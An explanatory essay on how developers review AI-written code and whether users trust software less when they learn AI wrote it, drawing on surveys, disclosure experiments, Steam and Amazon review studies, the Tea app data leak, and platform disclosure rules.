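In an invented example, a developer thinks any AI-written change has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a careful check takes 15 minutes. A fault in a small internal tool would take an hour to repair later, so the expected repair time is 3 minutes (5% of 60), and the developer skips the check. A fault in the payment system would take 40 hours to repair, so the expected repair time is 120 minutes, and the developer does the check, despite distrusting both changes equally.

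Developers have less reason to check code when they spend the 15 minutes but colleagues and customers bear most of the 40 hours. If only half an hour of the repair work would fall to the developer, skipping the check adds an expected 1.5 minutes to their own work, so skipping it looks sensible even for the payment system.

Checking AI code may also take longer than people expect. In Sonar's survey, 38% said that AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, and 27% said it takes less. 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. In *The AI trust gap*, a post on Sonar's blog, Okuneva suggests that many developers skip checks because reviewing AI code is hard work. Queues of unreviewed changes add pressure, and passing tests make it easier to stop reviewing, as they did for one participant in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues.

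Low stated trust is therefore poor evidence that AI code gets careful review. A high acceptance rate is also poor evidence of trust, because a developer who accepts a suggestion may believe it is right, or may be tired, short of time or relying on a colleague to catch mistakes. *On the need to rethink trust in AI assistants for software development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on the subject and found that software researchers rarely define trust, and that many treat it as the likelihood that someone accepts what the AI produces.

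### Trust that matches reliability

Baltes and colleagues point out that researchers in related fields separate appropriate trust from inappropriate trust. Trust is appropriate, or calibrated, when it matches how reliable the code is. Too much trust lets faults reach users, while too little wastes reviewers' time and delays or blocks sound changes. Raising or lowering developers' trust in AI would therefore help only if it brought that trust closer to the code's actual reliability.

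This invented example shows why reviewers' average level of trust matters less than which changes they doubt. A team receives 100 AI-written changes. Of the 80 routine changes, 2 are faulty, and of the 20 complicated ones, 6 are faulty. The reviewers have time to check 20 changes closely, and a close check finds every fault.

| Which 20 changes they check | Faults found | Faults that reach users |
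|---|---|---|
| 20 chosen at random | 1.6 on average | 6.4 on average |
| The 20 complicated ones | 6 | 2 |

The reviewers do the same amount of work in both cases. Real reviewers may do the opposite of the example's recommendation. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, which is when they most needed to be suspicious. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

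An "AI" label is a crude guide to how far code can be trusted. Agents differ widely in reliability, as Kraishan's revert rates suggest, and one pull request can combine a person's code, generated code, generated tests and later manual fixes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that a warning badge can replace testing. A more useful record would show which parts the AI wrote, what somebody has checked, and how often similar changes have failed in that project.

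Disclosure can still help reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants could not reliably tell whether a machine had written code. Rahman and colleagues report that when participants were told it had, they put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at repairing the code.

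## Do users trust a product less when its code comes from AI?

Unlike reviewers, users almost never see a product's code. They see a description, some ratings and the running product, and few makers mention who or what wrote the code. Whether AI wrote it can therefore affect users' trust only if somebody tells them or they guess.

The available evidence comes from opinion surveys, experiments on other kinds of work, and reviews of games and books. No one seems to have published an experiment in which people see the same app but are told different things about who wrote its code. There also seems to be no comparison of an app's ratings or sales before and after its maker disclosed AI-written code.

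### What American consumers said in 2025

The answers below come from the most direct survey, Legit Security's *Survey Reveals Consumer Sentiment on AI-Created Apps*. The polling firm Dynata questioned 1,000 American consumers for it. Legit Security sells tools for securing software, including AI-written code.

| Topic | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who writes a typical mobile app's code | 22% think AI writes most of it |
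| Learning that a favourite app uses AI-written code | 25% would lose trust, 51% say it would have no effect |
| The same, among the youngest adults (Gen Z) | 34% would trust the app more |
| Learning that AI-written code caused a security flaw in an app they use | 26% would try to avoid all apps with AI-written code, 33% would be more cautious |

The title of Legit Security's press release, *1 in 4 Americans Would Abandon Their Favorite Apps* (2025), overstates these answers. A quarter of people said they would lose some trust in a favourite app, and about a quarter said they would try to avoid AI-written apps after a security flaw, but neither answer means they would give up a favourite app.

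Consumers were probably right about the typical app in 2025, although Legit Security also treats the 22% as a sign that they overestimate how much code people still write. AI was writing a large share of new code by then, but most apps consist mainly of older code. The Software Improvement Group put AI's share of enterprise code in production at 1.9% in early 2026. Even if the true share was several times higher, it was far from a majority.

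The result for Gen Z is the least certain. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents were Gen Z, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. Young Americans' general view of AI has also worsened since the survey. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question was not about code, but the 34% might well be lower today.

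Legit Security's figures all describe how people expect to feel about news they have not received. Someone who says they would lose trust in their favourite app may keep using it because their friends, photos or records are there. The company also benefits if the public worries about AI-written code, because it sells the kind of security testing it advises software makers to use in response.

### Experiments on disclosing AI use

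Experiments avoid part of this problem by telling some people about AI use, saying nothing to others and comparing the reactions. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 of them, which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Disclosure lowered trust in every one:

- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading.
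- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after disclosure.

Trust still fell when people heard that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked the result, and it also fell among people who used AI often. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), which summarises this research, Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people see AI use as a less proper way to do the job.

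Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, so a developer deciding whether to disclose it has to weigh a certain loss of trust against a larger but uncertain one. As an invented example, suppose disclosure reduces users' trust by 20% and exposure reduces it by 35%. Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 57% (20 divided by 35). Users can't see the code, so the chance is usually much lower than that, and a developer who thinks only about trust has a reason to say nothing.

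Studies of creative writing and news found a similar penalty, but not in every case. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that readers trusted news articles with a one-line AI notice about as much as articles with no notice. A detailed notice lowered the average trust score for lifestyle articles from 9.9 to 9.2 but did not change it for political articles.

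Of these results, the one from advertising is closest to a buying decision. MediaCat UK reports that in eight studies, some using data from Meta, AI disclosures cut the share of people who clicked on an advert by 2.23 percentage points. People took the disclosure as a sign of low effort and assumed the product was poor too. The drop was larger for handmade goods and smaller when the advert emphasised the efficiency of machines.

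### What may carry over to software

Most of these experiments concern work in which people value the maker's effort or voice, such as a story, a design or a teacher's judgement. Few people care whether a person typed the code of a calculator app. Software is also closer to the efficient machine in the advertising studies than to the handmade goods.

People can also often test software for themselves, and in other fields they mark AI down less when it performs well. *Not all AI is created equal* pools 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, they responded slightly less favorably to AI than to people, by 0.21 standard deviations. At that gap, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a person about 44% of the time. The gap was 0.53 where AI did the job worse than people, 0.23 where it did equally well, and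 0.11 where it did better, though that last gap could be due to chance.

The gap also depended on the human's expertise. People preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 standard deviations but did not prefer human amateurs to AI. AI authorship may therefore put off few users of a small app that an amateur would otherwise have written, or that would not otherwise exist. These comparisons are between different studies, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied performance or expertise directly.

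Using an app does not reveal everything about it, though.

| What a user wants to know | When use reveals it |
|---|---|
| Does it do the job? | Within minutes |
| Does it crash or lose data? | Within days or months |
| Will somebody keep it working? | After a year or more |
| Are my data safe? | Often only after a leak |

Economists call the first two experience qualities, because buyers learn about them through use. They call qualities like the last credence qualities, because buyers have to take them on trust. Deng and colleagues found a live application that had no password check, but its users would have noticed nothing wrong, since their own logins worked. If a label affects trust in software at all, it should matter most for apps that hold money, medical records or private messages, and least for a free puzzle game.

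### Games that disclose AI on Steam

Steam, the largest shop for computer games, is a good place to see how customers react to software with an AI label. Its owner, Valve, has required developers to disclose generative AI on a game's store page since January 2024. In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) collected 508,192 English reviews of games with the AI label and games that used procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from a designer's rules. Each review either recommends the game or does not.

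| Share of reviews that recommend the game | Procedural generation | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 86.3% | 68.4% |
| Paid games | 86.9% | 78.9% |
| Free games | 83.1% | 50.1% |
| Reviewers who had played for at least two hours | 91.0% | 79.5% |

The gap is about 18 points overall but 8 among paid games. Many of the free AI games were probably made quickly and cheaply, and would have received poor reviews even without the label. Games with the AI label still did worse after Bazzaz and Cooper allowed for price, playing time and whether the game was finished.

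Little of this gap comes from reviewers who openly object to AI. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI-labelled games mention AI, and about half of those still recommend the game. Leaving out all the reviews that mention AI would raise the share of recommendations only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. The rest of the gap must come from reviewers who disliked the games for other reasons or objected to AI without mentioning it. The reviews don't show how many reviewers are in each group.

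Other comparisons on Steam have the same problem. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) finds that AI-labelled games had review scores 11.9 points lower than a comparison group, but does not treat this as an effect of the label. The comparison games were unusually well liked, with a median of 97.8% positive reviews. The paper also cites estimates that about a fifth of new games in 2025 disclosed using AI and that labelled games have earned $660 million in total, so people do buy games with the label.

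In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) found that the rate of AI-related words in negative reviews was 22.3% for 70 games with an AI disclosure label and 17.2% for 19 games without one. The 5-point gap could be chance, since the data are consistent with a rate anywhere from 3 points lower to 13 points higher for labelled games. The word list also includes "lazy" and "soulless", which players used about disappointing games long before generative AI.

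Few of these complaints are about code. Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 reviews that mentioned AI and found that players mostly objected to robotic voices, careless translations and pictures with extra fingers. A few blamed bugs on AI-written code, but they were guessing, because players can't see who wrote the code.

Some reviewers who spotted several AI-made pictures or songs began to doubt everything else in the game, including parts that people had probably made. Others enjoyed a game but refused to recommend it on principle. Bazzaz and Cooper chose mostly negative reviews for this part of their research, so it shows the kinds of objection but not how common each one is.

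### Suspicion when there is no label

Most products carry no AI label, so users who care whether AI was used have to guess. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied such guesses in 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of the reviews. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, but some reviewers in every category, including gardening, suspected AI.

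Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" just as an insult for shallow writing. Dibia did not establish which books AI had written, so the figures measure reviewers' suspicions, right or wrong.

Average ratings can hide such suspicion. The book that drew the most accusations had 4.1 stars overall, but half of its critical reviews alleged that AI wrote it. An app could also keep a good average rating in a store while many of its unhappy users blame AI. Some readers, though, may have decided that a book was bad before they suspected AI, and then used AI to explain why.

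People often misjudge whether something was made with AI, and a wrong guess can still reduce demand for it. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs.

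Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found something similar among 69 readers with expertise in machine learning. The readers were confident but could not reliably tell which research summaries AI had written, and their beliefs about AI use affected their ratings. They gave the highest ratings to summaries that people had written and AI had then edited. Many commercial programs have a similar mix of human and AI work, but their users usually can't see the code, whereas readers can see all of a summary.

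### How poor products lower trust in good ones

When buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they judge each product by the average quality. The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970, using second-hand cars. In the invented example below, a sound, well-maintained app is worth $10 to a buyer and a carelessly made one is worth nothing.

| Invented example | Before the surge | After the surge |
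|---|---|---|
| New apps | 100 | 200 |
| Sound apps among them | 60 | 70 |
| Chance that an unfamiliar app is sound | 60% | 35% |
| Most that a buyer would risk on one | $6 | $3.50 |

There are more sound apps than before, and none of them has got worse, but buyers will now pay little more than half as much for an app they don't know. A careful developer who needs $5 per buyer to pay for support and updates could stay in business before the surge but not after it. When such developers leave, average quality drops again, and buyers become even more wary. The same reasoning applies to free apps, except that users risk their time and personal data instead of money.

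Sellers of good products can escape this if buyers have a sign of quality that is hard to fake. In Legit Security's survey, 53% of people took an app's presence in an official store as a sign of security, 46% its privacy policy and 45% a well-known brand. Those signs favour established companies over newcomers, no matter how good the newcomer's app is.

Professional design is also becoming a less useful sign that an app can be trusted. It would persuade 42% of Millennials and Gen Z that an app is secure, compared with 16% of baby boomers. A polished look once showed that somebody had spent time or money on the product, but an AI tool can now produce one in minutes, regardless of the code's quality. Fleishman's difficulty identifying serious developers is an example.

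There is no good measure yet of whether trust in new apps overall has fallen. Demirer and colleagues found that use of new apps stayed flat, which could mean that users have become warier or that the extra apps were not worth using.

Hobbyists who keep old games playable offer a clearer example. Some write emulators, which let a modern computer imitate an old console. Others make "decomps", reconstructing a game's source code from the finished program so that the game can run on new machines. This used to take years of tedious work, so a finished project was a sign that its makers cared about accuracy.

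In *All My Hobbies Are Getting Slopped Up, And It’s Exhausting*, the journalist Chris Person (2026) writes that a flood of AI-made game ports has made it hard to tell "who cares and who doesn't", and that a port that runs may still not match the original game. Person is now suspicious of new projects, so even careful ones get a less warm welcome than they once would have.

Luke Street, a developer in the same community, decided to close decomp.dev, a website that tracked the progress of these projects, because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken" by people abusing work that others had shared openly. He accepts that AI can speed up the work considerably when people guide it and review the code. As in Akerlof's account, a careful contributor has withdrawn something useful, but Street's complaint is about abuse, not users' trust. This is also the experience of one community,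 whose members value craft more than most app users do.

Person also mentions a dispute over Ship of Harkinian, a computer version of a 1998 Zelda game. Some fans were angry when its team admitted to having used AI for years. This is a rare case of users learning where the code of a program they already liked came from. If these fans couldn't tell while playing, they were angry more about how the team had worked and what it had kept quiet than about how the game ran. That fits Schilke and Reimann's finding that late exposure does more damage than early disclosure.

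### The Tea breach and misplaced blame

People can also blame AI for failures that it did not cause. Tea is an app in which women share warnings and notes about men they might date. On 25 July 2025, its owners discovered that outsiders had taken about 72,000 images from its stored files, including around 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to prove who they were. Commentators soon blamed vibe coding, as Bloomberg Law's *Trouble Brews for Tea App Amid Vibe Coding Allegations* (2025) reported in August.

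According to Tea's *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident*, the images were in an old storage system that held data from before 24 February 2024. Tea had since moved to a more secure system but had not transferred some of the old content. Willison, in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, concludes that vibe coding was not to blame, because it was nowhere near practical for building such a system at that time.

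The dates support this, since Cursor's agent and Claude Code both came later. They don't rule out all AI help, because Copilot and ChatGPT were already available when Tea was using the old storage system, and a programmer could have pasted in a faulty setting from either. But nobody has produced evidence of that, and leaving old files in a less secure place when moving to a new system, as Tea describes doing, is a familiar mistake.

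Tea had also kept identity documents that it no longer needed. It stopped asking for them in 2023, and says it kept the images to meet law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) includes advice that companies should store only essential data and securely discard verification data after checking a person's identity. Following that advice would have protected most of the women whose documents leaked, whether a person or AI had written the code.

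Willison added on 28 July that the news site 404 Media had confirmed a second leak, of more than a million direct messages, some of them from that same week. Those messages could not all have come from a system that Tea had stopped using in February 2024, so the company's explanation rules out vibe coding as the cause of the first leak only. The cause of the second leak and the origin of the code involved remain unknown.

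Such mistaken blame could affect other companies. If 26% of people really would try to avoid every app with AI-written code after a flaw caused by AI, they would presumably do the same after a flaw they wrongly blamed on AI. As with the Amazon outages that the press linked to AI, the accusation spreads within days, while an account of the actual cause may take weeks or never appear.

### What disclosure rules leave out

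Disclosure rules could replace some of this guesswork, but the existing ones cover little of what users would need to know about code. Valve rewrote Steam's disclosure form in January 2026. The new wording, as quoted by GosuGamers, focuses on content that players see or hear, such as artwork, sound, story and translations, and not on "efficiency gains" from AI-powered development tools. Developers need not disclose tools such as code helpers, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*.

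| Rule | Who gets the information | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, since January 2026 | Buyers, on the store page | Art, sound, story and translation, and content that AI creates during play | Code written with AI tools |
| Amazon, for self-published books, since September 2023 | Amazon, which does not show it to buyers | Text, images and translations that AI generated | Work that AI only helped with |
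| Fedora | The project's reviewers | Substantial AI help, including with code | People who only use the software |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who deal with AI systems or see certain AI-made content | Chatbots and generated media, mainly | Who wrote an ordinary product's code |

Under Valve's rule, a game with hand-drawn art and code written entirely by an agent carries no AI label, while a hand-coded game needs one if AI drew a few of its icons. A buyer who assumes that a game without the label was made without AI will often be wrong. PC Gamer points out that a broader rule might cover a developer who had used Claude for a few snippets of code. If almost every game carried the label, it would no longer help buyers choose.

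All these rules also depend on people reporting their own AI use truthfully. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* describes Steam's rule as loosely enforced, and some of the reviewers in Bazzaz and Cooper's study complained that a game contained more AI material than its developer had admitted. Dibia cites research on self-published novels that found no disclosure in any of the books with substantial AI text, although some of the authors may have told Amazon privately. If exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, but few people get caught, we would expect people to keep quiet in public.

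More detailed notices might not solve the problem either. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* cites focus groups that wanted more information than a simple label, but the experiment on news articles found that a detailed notice could lower trust. Lower trust would be useful if it steered people away from unsafe products. A label about code origin can't do that reliably, because it doesn't show whether anyone tested the code, who will fix it or what happens to users' data. A label saying that people wrote the code for Tea's old storage system would probably have been accurate, but the identity documents would still have been exposed.
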